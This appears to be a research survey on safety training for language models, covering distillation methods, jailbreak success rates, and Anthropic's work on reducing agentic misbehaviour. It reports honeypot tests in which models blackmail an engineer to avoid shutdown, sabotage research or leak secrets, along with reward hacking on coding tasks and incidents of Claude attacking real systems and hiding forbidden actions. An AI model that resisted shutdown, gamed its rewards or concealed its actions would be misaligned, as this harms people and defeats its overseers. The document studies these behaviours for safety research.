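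$p_0$ is the frozen teacher, $p_\theta$ is the student, and $c_q$ is the instruction for that type of request. This is context distillation again, except that the student writes the text. In the main experiments, the researchers averaged this divergence with the one in the opposite direction. Using only the direction in the formula made Qwen3-0.6B safer but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 6.4% to 10.3%.

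A small example shows where the loss concentrates. A user asks how to break into a shed, and for simplicity each position has only two possible tokens:

| Position | Teacher | Student | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token: "I" or "Sure" | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.80 | 1.15 |
| A later token: "the" or "your" | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.006 |

The first token counts about 200 times as much as the later one. In SFT on a fixed refusal, the loss would be 1.61 for "I" and 0.43 for a later "the", a ratio of less than four. Much of that 0.43 comes from the teacher's almost random choice between two words, but SFT still pushes the student towards whichever word is in the data. Over many sampled replies these pushes would cancel out, but with one reply to each prompt they mostly add noise.

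The student also encounters its own mistakes when it writes its own text. If it starts to explain how to break the lock, it learns from the teacher's probabilities what should follow that bad start. This has a similar effect to Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, but nobody has to write the harmful openings.

### Choosing the teacher's instruction

OPSA teaches nothing if the instruction doesn't change the teacher's behaviour. The researchers measure this before training with the teacher flip rate. It is the share of all harmful requests to which the model replies unsafely without the instruction and safely with it:

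$$\text{TFR}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{unsafe without } c \text{ and safe with } c\right]$$

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the instruction makes 62 of those replies safe. The flip rate is 62%, although the instruction corrected 77.5% of the unsafe replies. A model that gave unsafe replies to only 20 requests could not have a flip rate above 20%. The rate is therefore useful for comparing instructions on the same model, but not for comparing models.

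GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions. The researchers chose three, with low, medium and high flip rates, and trained three small students with each. The instruction with the lowest flip rates of the three, 9% to 19%, told the model to "never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently". The one with the highest had rates of 54% to 78%. In all three models, the higher an instruction's flip rate before training, the fewer harmful replies the model gave afterwards.

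The paper's figures show a matching rise in over-refusal, although the paper reports none. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of the harmless prompts in one test after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% after training with the strongest. These runs used only 96 harmful prompts, so the full training set may give a better balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

The strongest instruction also forbids the teacher from offering a safer or educational version of the request. A student trained this way would learn brief, flat refusals, which would be poor replies to someone in distress who needs a crisis line. A developer could instead search for an instruction that tells the teacher to offer a safe alternative, and score it on the quality of the refusals as well as the flip rate.

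### What the gains measure

*Reducing the Safety Tax* combines five tests into one safety score. Three measure harmful replies and two measure refusals of harmless prompts, and the score is 100 minus the average of the five percentages. OPSA scored 8.85 points higher than ThinkSafe on R1-Distill-1.5B (78.08 against 69.23) and 5.49 points higher on Qwen3-0.6B (88.18 against 82.69). The 8.85-point gain is the average drop across the five percentages, compared with a student that had already had safety training.

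| | R1-Distill-1.5B, ThinkSafe | R1-Distill-1.5B, OPSA | Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe | Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, average of three tests | 42.0% | 32.3% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, average of two tests | 13.9% | 6.3% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Reasoning, average of five tests | 57.6% | 60.9% | 44.3% | 48.0% |

For Qwen3-0.6B, about 60% of the gain came from refusing fewer harmless prompts. OPSA's teacher had an explicit instruction to answer those prompts, whereas ThinkSafe's student answered them as usual, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training. The gains were smaller for larger students, and for Qwen3-8B the two methods were nearly tied, at 96.38 and 96.08.

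The results on jailbreaks fit the explanation about early tokens better. When an attacker supplied the opening of the reply, attacks on R1-Distill-1.5B succeeded 3.6% of the time with OPSA and 14.3% with ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, OPSA reduced the success rate to zero. But when the attacker was a model that kept revising its prompt based on the student's replies, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five students. On Qwen3-0.6B, that attack succeeded 33.8% of the time with OPSA and 25.8% with ThinkSafe.

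### Where the teacher's corrections fail

On-policy training assumes that the teacher can correct whatever the student writes. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by having the student start a reply to a harmful request and the instructed teacher finish it. The share of safe results, which they call the teacher rescue rate, fell sharply as the student's part grew longer. Once the student has written several paragraphs of a harmful answer, the teacher tends to continue it despite the instruction, so its probabilities are no longer a good guide for training the student.

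During training, EOPSA limits the student's replies to the longest of 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of them. In the plotted example, the limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 at step 50, by which time the student was making fewer bad starts. Adjusting the limit this way worked better than any fixed length tested.

The researchers also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, but more than half of the divergence in those tokens was unrelated to safety, because the instruction had also changed the teacher's grammar and style. They used a model to sort the words on which teacher and student disagreed, and kept only those that marked a turn towards refusal, a check for risk, or a mention of harm.

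For Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

| | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Reasoning | Tokens per reply used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% | – |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3% | 362 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 83.7% | 13.4% | 60.0% | 934 |
| ThinkSafe (SFT on own replies) | 79.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% | 1,070 |
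| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9% | 797 |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% | 7 |

GRPO gives one reward to a whole reply, so the student gets no signal about which words caused the problem. EOPSA got the best safety results from about seven tokens per reply. It also took 94% less time than OPSA to generate replies and 97% less to train on them, mainly because it used much less data. ThinkSafe led to the fewest refusals of harmless requests on all three models in the main comparison, so a developer who cares most about over-refusal may still prefer it.

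Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, narrow the training in another way. They find the direction in the student's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and add it to a copy of the student. This copy refuses everything, even requests for a recipe, and serves as the teacher. They then pick the 50 tokens whose probabilities the change raises most consistently, and compute the loss on those tokens alone:

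$$\sum_{v \in S} p_s(v) \log \frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens, $p_s$ the student and $p_t$ the teacher. This partial sum isn't a true divergence. It is smallest when the student gives each of these tokens about 37% of the teacher's probability, so the student stops short of copying a teacher that always refuses.

SafeSteer uses 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find the direction and the tokens, then trains on only 100 harmful prompts. It lowered the average attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 4.59% to 1.48%, while general ability stayed about the same. On Llama-3-8B the rate barely changed, from 3.75% to 3.54%. DPO on an equal mixture of safety and helpfulness preferences raised the two models' rates to 8.89% and 15.76%. Those preference pairs came from an existing dataset, so this isn't a test of DPO on the student's own ranked replies, which is how Wang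 and colleagues got their safest students. SafeSteer's teacher also refuses harmless requests, so it's worth checking the student for over-refusal.

### Learning from a separately trained teacher

A student can't learn much new from a prompted copy of itself. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that had been trained differently. SafeLM-1.7B learned about safety during pretraining, from web pages that its developers had rewritten as safer text, refusals and moral lessons. Safety learned this way survives later training unusually well, but SafeLM is weak at other tasks, so the researchers wanted to pass on its safety without its weaknesses.

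Their student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. It wrote text from SafeLM's safety prompts and learned from SafeLM's probabilities, while also training on ordinary instruction data. The researchers then trained each finished model on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety, and compared attack success rates:

| | Before mathematics training | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
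| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student, SFT-style distillation from SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

All the students looked safe at first, but only on-policy training with SafeLM produced safety that lasted. The version trained on text written by SafeLM also used the opposite direction of the KL divergence from the on-policy version, so who wrote the text may not explain the whole difference between them.

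The method also worked with larger students from another family, though less well. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% with ordinary safety training. SafeLM and the Llama models split text into different tokens. For example, "ammonium" is one token in SafeLM but two in the Llama models, "ammon" and "ium". The researchers therefore first grouped tokens that covered the same text. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, a simpler method that compared tokens by position gave an attack success rate of 23.6%, worse than ordinary safety training.

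The advantage disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in the study. A developer should vet such a teacher carefully, because Tang and colleagues found that hidden preferences also pass easily between different models when the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities.

### When a safer teacher makes the student less safe

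The study by Zhang and colleagues is a warning about the simplest approach. They gave o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on its replies by SFT. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of prompts, fewer than any student. Training on its replies nevertheless made the students worse:

| | Before | All replies | Simple refusals only |
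|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The small rise for Llama could be due to chance, but the researchers repeated the training several times and found that the other two rises were not. Larger versions with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe.

A model judge classed 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject or of a dangerous role-play. Removing the borderline replies helped all three students, probably because the students had learned from them to engage with dangerous subjects without learning o1-mini's judgement about where to stop. The researchers also used o1-mini's replies as they were, so some may have been harmful, and the prompts were all meant to test safety. A guard model and some ordinary harmless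 data might have prevented part of the damage.

Keeping only simple refusals discards careful replies, which are often the most useful ones. Deliberative alignment is better when the teacher's reasoning is available, because the student can then learn why a reply stops where it does. Training on simple refusals also didn't prevent a loss of mathematical ability, as Llama's score on a mathematics test fell from 70.4% to 61.5%.

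### The effect of the chat template

Assistants normally receive a conversation in a chat template, with special markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested how the template affects a student that learns harmless tasks from a larger model in the same family. They trained the student on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, with and without the markers, and used the markers in every test.

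In one test, Gemma-2-2B complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests before training, 19.2% after training without markers, and 51.4% after training with them. It complied with 53.2% after SFT on the same data with markers, so the larger teacher didn't cause the increase. But students trained with markers followed ordinary instructions better, which is why developers use markers.

The large rise in the rate appeared only when both the teacher and Gemma's student used markers. The rate was 18.3% when only the student used them and 16.9% when only the teacher did. These results suggest that the combination matters most, although the researchers conclude that the student's template does. Teacher and student normally both use markers, so any developer who distils general skills into a safe student should include safety data or repeat the safety training afterwards.

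Templates also matter when repairing a model. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repaired models that an attacker had trained to write database queries well and also to answer harmful requests. They used two teachers: the original safe model for harmful prompts and the compromised model for database tasks. When the attack used the attacker's own template and the repair used Llama-2's usual one, harmful replies under the usual template fell to 2.3%, compared with 47.6% and 84.0% for two earlier methods. The student kept its skill with databases.

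When the repair and the test both used a minimal template, the rate of harmful replies was 19.3%, but even the original Llama-2 had a rate of 18.6% in that format. Despite its title, the paper computes the loss on text from a dataset, not on the student's own writing, so the results support using two teachers more than they support on-policy training.

### Practical choices

Harmless data should nearly always be part of the mix, though the best share depends on the method. Qi and colleagues gave it 80% of the weight in their loss, using the student's own earlier answers to harmless instructions, which preserved its ordinary behaviour. Shang and colleagues gave ordinary instruction data a 30% share. Removing it lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama's general ability from 51.1% to 47.4% and made the student's safety less durable. OPSA seems to work well across a fairly wide range of mixes.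 It beat ThinkSafe in 46 of 48 comparisons, which used one to ten harmless prompts for each harmful one and 8 to 128 harmful prompts.

The choice between adapters and full fine-tuning usually matters less than the data. When Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma on o1-mini's replies, the rate of unsafe replies was 21.6% with an adapter and 19.8% with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning may help when the data are good. With ThinkSafe, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful replies to 19.0% of requests after full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues reported 37.4% with an adapter, although the two studies' tests weren't identical. Adapters need much less memory, so it makes sense to use them to compare teachers and datasets, then try full fine-tuning on the best candidate.

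Safety training can work with little data. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful examples and SafeSteer's training stage used 100 harmful prompts, while training on 28,000 replies from o1-mini did harm. On Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 8.3 points when both used 4,000 prompts, a tenth of OPSA's usual number. These studies started from models that already had some safety training or could refuse when told to, so a newly pretrained student may need more data. A few hundred varied harmful prompts, with at least as many harmless ones, would be a reasonable start. The developer can then add examples of whatever the student still gets wrong.

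## A worked example: teaching a model to give ethical advice

Most of the methods so far deal with users who ask for something harmful. A model that works as an agent, reading email and operating software by itself, can also do harm that nobody requested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic addressed a fault of this kind in Claude, including what failed and what worked. Much of the training data came from the model being trained.

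### The fault and its likely cause

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. These are honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios that give a model the chance and a motive to misbehave. In one, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. A model that misbehaves threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Two other tests offer a chance to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

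Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training for other skills might have done so, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think a gap was the main cause. Nearly all of Claude's safety data at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so very little of it resembled an agent handling a company's email unsupervised.

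They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. It treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction would, with an AI that fights for survival. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites separate evidence that models tend to revert to pretrained behaviour after later training. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the Claude character more than the model's general idea of how an AI behaves. But the model still misbehaved often when the AI was named Claude, so the change of name doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour.

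### Training on cases like the test

The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The student answered them, and a model judge kept the transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option, about 10,000 in all, or 30 million tokens. Although every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test, training on them only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, probably because that model was no better than Claude at judging how an agent should behave in these situations.

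The next attempt used context distillation. Kutasov and colleagues got the best results by instructing the model to admit uncertainty, act openly and within society's rules, and argue loudly against a rule that seems unjust, but leave the final decision to people. Training on the replies generated with this instruction reduced the rate to about 3%.

The replies in both datasets refused to misbehave, so the difference must lie in the rest of the text. In a printed example without the instruction, an agent that assesses damage to fishing boats spends most of its answer on the dangers of a rival system, then takes two sentences to decline to sabotage it. In an example with the instruction, another agent recognizes that changing performance data would be falsifying records, and decides to document the situation and say openly that the criteria are flawed. The student learns from all of this text,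 but a filter that checks only the final action can't tell the two kinds of reply apart.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse of context distillation. They put an instruction to use any means necessary before well-behaved replies and kept it there during training. The student had to learn to behave well despite the instruction, and this reduced misbehaviour more than training without the instruction did.

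With about 85 million tokens of test-like data, the rate fell to around 1%, but this training didn't reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on any of this data. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on test-like data had made the tests less informative about how the model behaved elsewhere.

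### Writing the advice dialogues

Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that didn't resemble the test. In their best dataset, the dilemma belongs to the user, who wants something reasonable and could get it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant gives advice, and has no goal of its own to protect and no tools to misuse.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data and was also the student. The larger Claude Opus 4 was available, but it was more prone to the very misbehaviour that the project was meant to remove. The pipeline has six steps:

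1. Claude receives the constitution and a short description of the worrying behaviour, and lists the principles that bear on it.
2. For each principle, it invents several types of prompt and then a scenario for each type, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated work.
3. It drafts a system prompt and a message from the user.
4. It reviews the draft and rewrites it to sound more natural.
5. It writes a reply with an added instruction that encourages it to follow the constitution.
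6. A fresh copy of Claude reads the whole conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the reply to fit it better.

The student trains on the result without the added instruction or the extract from the constitution.

In one dialogue, which Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, the user is in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid. Automated defences need a person's approval to affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers have started to exploit the wait for approval, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%.

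Claude declines to pick a number. It explains that the choice depends on details of the grid that it doesn't know, and that the operations teams, the company's leadership and possibly regulators should make it. It then asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of the earlier blackout and suggests that the approval process could be faster. It also proposes that small, reversible measures run instantly and automatically, while anything that could seriously disrupt service requires human approval.

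The reply is useful and never lectures the user, but it is long, and a user who wanted a figure might find it evasive. It is valuable as training data because it explains why a person should keep control of a serious decision even when a machine would be faster.

The guidance for step 4 lists signs that a model wrote the prompt. Too many system prompts began with "You are". Users introduced themselves by name, gave far more background than a real person would, and arranged it in tidy paragraphs. Some system prompts claimed the assistant had information or tools that it clearly didn't have. Claude then spent its reply pointing this out, which spoiled the dialogue as an example of ethical advice. The remedy was to paste the information into the user's message, or to ask openly for role play if the scenario was too far-fetched.

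### What made the dialogues work

The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypot tests.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, replies written under the best instruction (29 million) | about 3% |
| The same method with more data (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice dialogues (3 million) | about 1% |
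| Advice dialogues without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice dialogues without step 6 | 19% |

Three million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data. The student trained on advice also had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of the automated assessment, where the test-like data had failed.

The last row is the most informative because it shows that the advice dialogues barely helped without the final rewrite, even though the replies had already been written under an instruction to follow the constitution. Moving the dilemma from the assistant to the user therefore achieved little by itself. Step 6 resembles the revision step of Constitutional AI, except that the model sees the relevant passage when rewriting instead of a randomly drawn principle. Skipping step 4 changed the result by no more than the margin of error, so a developer with a small budget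 would do better to spend it on the replies.

This also complicates the comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues don't report giving the test-like replies the same final rewrite, so some of the 28-fold reduction in tokens may come from better replies rather than the change of subject. Training on test-like data with rewritten replies would have separated the two effects.

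The dialogues are also closer to the test than they first appear. Step 1 starts from a description of the fault, which is the model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The power-grid dialogue is about whether people should keep control over an automated system, which is also the issue when a company decides to wipe its email agent. It is impressive that training on giving advice transferred to taking action, but both involve much the same principle. The broader assessment is better evidence that the training generalized.

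After training, the student also reasoned differently in the blackmail test. Before, a typical model called blackmail an ethical grey area and went ahead with it because the stakes were high. The trained student listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles, and concluded that it should accept the wipe because the company's leaders had approved it through a proper process.

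Kutasov and colleagues think the dialogues work because they teach ethical reasoning as well as right answers. This reasoning is in the explanation that the user sees, and the data contain no private reasoning. A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, gives this view some support. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, and it then boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects. The figure rose to 94.5% when each training reply began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer.

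But a sentence unrelated to boxes, which stated only that the question came from a larger set, raised it to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this, but it is a reason not to assume that added reasoning works because of its content. A similar control for the advice dialogues would replace Claude's ethical explanations with equally long and careful text on practical matters. De la Fuente and Conmy ran a test close to this for concern about animal welfare, and the students trained on ethical reasons showed more concern than those trained on practical ones.

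### Teaching the constitution through documents

A dialogue shows the assistant in one situation. Kutasov and colleagues also wanted to change what the model expects of AI systems in general, so they used synthetic document training. The model trains with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, on articles, stories and other texts that are written in the style of pretraining data and have no user or assistant turns.

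Claude writes the documents in layers, which helps to avoid thousands of versions of the same article:

1. It lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each type into subtypes, for example a French podcast known for its doubts about AI progress. This gives several thousand.
3. It drafts several documents for each subtype in one session, so that it can make them differ from each other.
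4. A fresh copy of Claude reviews each draft against the constitution and rewrites it.
5. A final scoring step removes documents that still conflict with the constitution.

The instructions call for a range of opinions, including some criticism of the constitution. They forbid dates, links, invented experts and claims about the outside world, because the student could learn these as facts. They also ban a list of names, including Chen, Sarah and Johnson, which Claude otherwise uses constantly. Any words attributed to Claude must fit the constitution, since the student may take them as evidence of how Claude behaves.

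To compare training on documents with training on chat, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write a question for each document, so that a lightly reworded version of the document became the answer. They trained separate models on the two forms. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and fabricated less about it. The difference was small on open-ended questions about values.

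Their explanation is that a model picks up facts from documents in pretraining, and learns from chat mostly how an assistant uses what it knows. If an assistant in the training data confidently states something the model has never come across, the model may learn that it's true, but may also learn that assistants make things up about that subject. A document is less likely to teach the model to make things up. This is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

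The corpus also contains stories. In an early experiment, a pretrained model wrote fiction about an AI that acts according to the constitution. Training on 14 million tokens of this fiction significantly reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots, although none of the stories was about blackmail. Later stories also described the AI's thoughts and showed what the researchers call good mental health, such as handling self-criticism and staying calm in a hard conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the psychological theme matters, and any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work equally well.

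With a large corpus that emphasised such stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is high because these students were base models with only some generic chat training, whereas the advice experiments began with the finished Sonnet 4. The two sets of results therefore can't be compared to tell which method is stronger. Adding documents kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested, but a model that blackmails someone in 19% of runs is still far from safe. Anthropic treats the documents as a foundation for other training.

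A student could learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that knew the text better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, so the knowledge seems to influence behaviour. However, the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The documents evidently teach the model about a character called Claude that it doesn't completely identify with.

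### Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Document training comes early, and later stages could undo it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and the other three had document training followed by different kinds of fine-tuning. They then trained these models with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The advantage of document training lasted throughout, and the models kept improving.

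They also found that reinforcement learning worked better with more varied tasks. Most of the original tasks consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt. Adding tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts made the honeypot results improve faster, even though the tools didn't help with the request. This fits the idea that the original fault came from a gap in the training data.

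All of this reinforcement learning rewarded good behaviour, so it was a mild test of whether the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, and other work suggests they wouldn't. When Khursheed and colleagues trained their constitution-following models on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating, the models learned to cheat. Mixing in rewards for following the constitution didn't help. But on short written tasks unlike the coding ones, the models cheated about half as often as the original model.

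*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a different use of synthetic documents. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 of them, which described exploiting flaws in its training tasks as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find the flaws. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they didn't prevent this.

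### Model spec midtraining

Anthropic's experiments used its own models, which outsiders can't train. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on open models. A model spec is a developer's statement of intended behaviour, much like a constitution. The student first trains on documents that discuss the spec, then is fine-tuned on example conversations that follow it. The first step is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

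Li and colleagues argue that example conversations leave too much open about why an assistant behaves as it does. Suppose the training data show an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. It might like affordable things or American things, or its preference might only be about cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a fondness for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

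The safety experiment used two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In the test, the model managed a company's email, learned that it might be replaced, and had a chance to leak secrets or endanger an employee.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
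| Fine-tuning on conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, not its reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test OpenAI's full method. The documents helped most when there were few conversations. With up to 80,000 conversations, fine-tuning Qwen3 on reasoning alone also brought the rate close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish between the methods. As with the advice dialogues, the spec covered the theme of the test, so the low rates are weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

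In their summary of the work, Li and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the documents. A Claude model seems most likely, because De la Fuente and Conmy report that Claude Opus wrote the replies for fine-tuning, and Khursheed and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the documents in a pipeline adapted from this one. The Qwen models learned from replies written by a stronger, separate model, whereas Sonnet 4 had learned from its own output.

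Using an outside teacher also made the models less capable, an effect that Li and colleagues didn't measure. De la Fuente and Conmy found it by testing the published Qwen3 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Retraining on data that included some of Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions restored most of the lost ability and kept misbehaviour low. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions didn't restore the ability. Adding Qwen's answers afterwards did, but it weakened the safe behaviour, so they have to be mixed in from the start.

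### Do reasons improve the rules?

Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one broke the rules into many detailed subrules. Both longer versions led to less misbehaviour. The explanations did more to prevent what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

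Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that had the same five rules but gave different reasons for them. The three models did about equally well on tests of honesty and misbehaviour, and further training that rewarded rule-breaking degraded them about equally. Two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in a test like Anthropic's.

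The quality of the reasons may explain the disagreement. Khursheed and colleagues' reasoned constitution derived every rule from loyalty to America. For example, the model should avoid harm because the world has to trust American AI. Li and colleagues explained why each rule made sense in itself. A model probably gets more help from a reason that bears on the case it is handling. Neither study tested this directly, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution.

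### Outside tests

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked the main results independently. They ran the published models through the email test and got 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the original 5% and 7%.

The cheese experiment held up less well. If documents and conversations really work together, their joint effect should be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Let $T$ be how often a model shows the trait, with the first subscript for documents and the second for conversations (1 if the model had them, 0 if not). The extra effect is

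$$T_{11} - T_{01} - T_{10} + T_{00}$$

Suppose a model chooses the cheaper item 40% of the time with neither documents nor conversations, 50% with documents alone and 45% with conversations alone. If it does so 55% of the time with both, the combined effect is just the sum of the two separate effects, and the formula gives zero. If it does so 65% of the time, the combination has added 10 points beyond that sum.

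Baines and colleagues measured this for both values in six models. Seven of the twelve results were above zero, one only marginally, and the other five were too close to zero to tell whether there was an effect. In their Llama model, the extra effect was 16 points for America and slightly negative for affordability. The original finding is real in some models, but a developer can't assume it will hold in a given one.

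Contradictory data did more damage. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the good conversations in Qwen2.5's fine-tuning data with replies that went against the spec, and misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still gave some protection, since the rate without them was 65%. When 20% of the conversations were contradictory, the rate was 67%, the same as before any training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting rate only when 80% were contradictory.

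In a second setting, models assigned crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. One model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same crew. When the two methods gave different crews, it followed the charter 90% of the time. After Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the examples to favour the lowest price, it followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter.

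A guard model can easily leave 2% of bad replies in a dataset, though these are usually not all of one kind. It would therefore be unwise to rely on documents to make up for careless fine-tuning data, or to judge the result by asking the model about its values.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. After training on documents, the largest model followed these clauses in 53% of cases, up from 19%, and a smaller model followed them in 37%, up from 26%. Explaining a rule in documents therefore helps, but much less than also showing the model how to apply it.

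Later training can weaken the behaviour even if nothing in that training conflicts with the spec. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training the published Qwen3 models on harmless instructions. The model without document training lost up to 88% of its improvement in the email test, and the model with document training lost up to 39%. They ran this experiment only once. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, was even less encouraging. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason, and there was no clear gain on realistic tasks.

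### How far the lesson spreads

Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover a few scenarios, that most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and that the methods may not work as well on more capable models or at other companies. They also say their audits can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

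Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside Claude at the same company, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Khursheed and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

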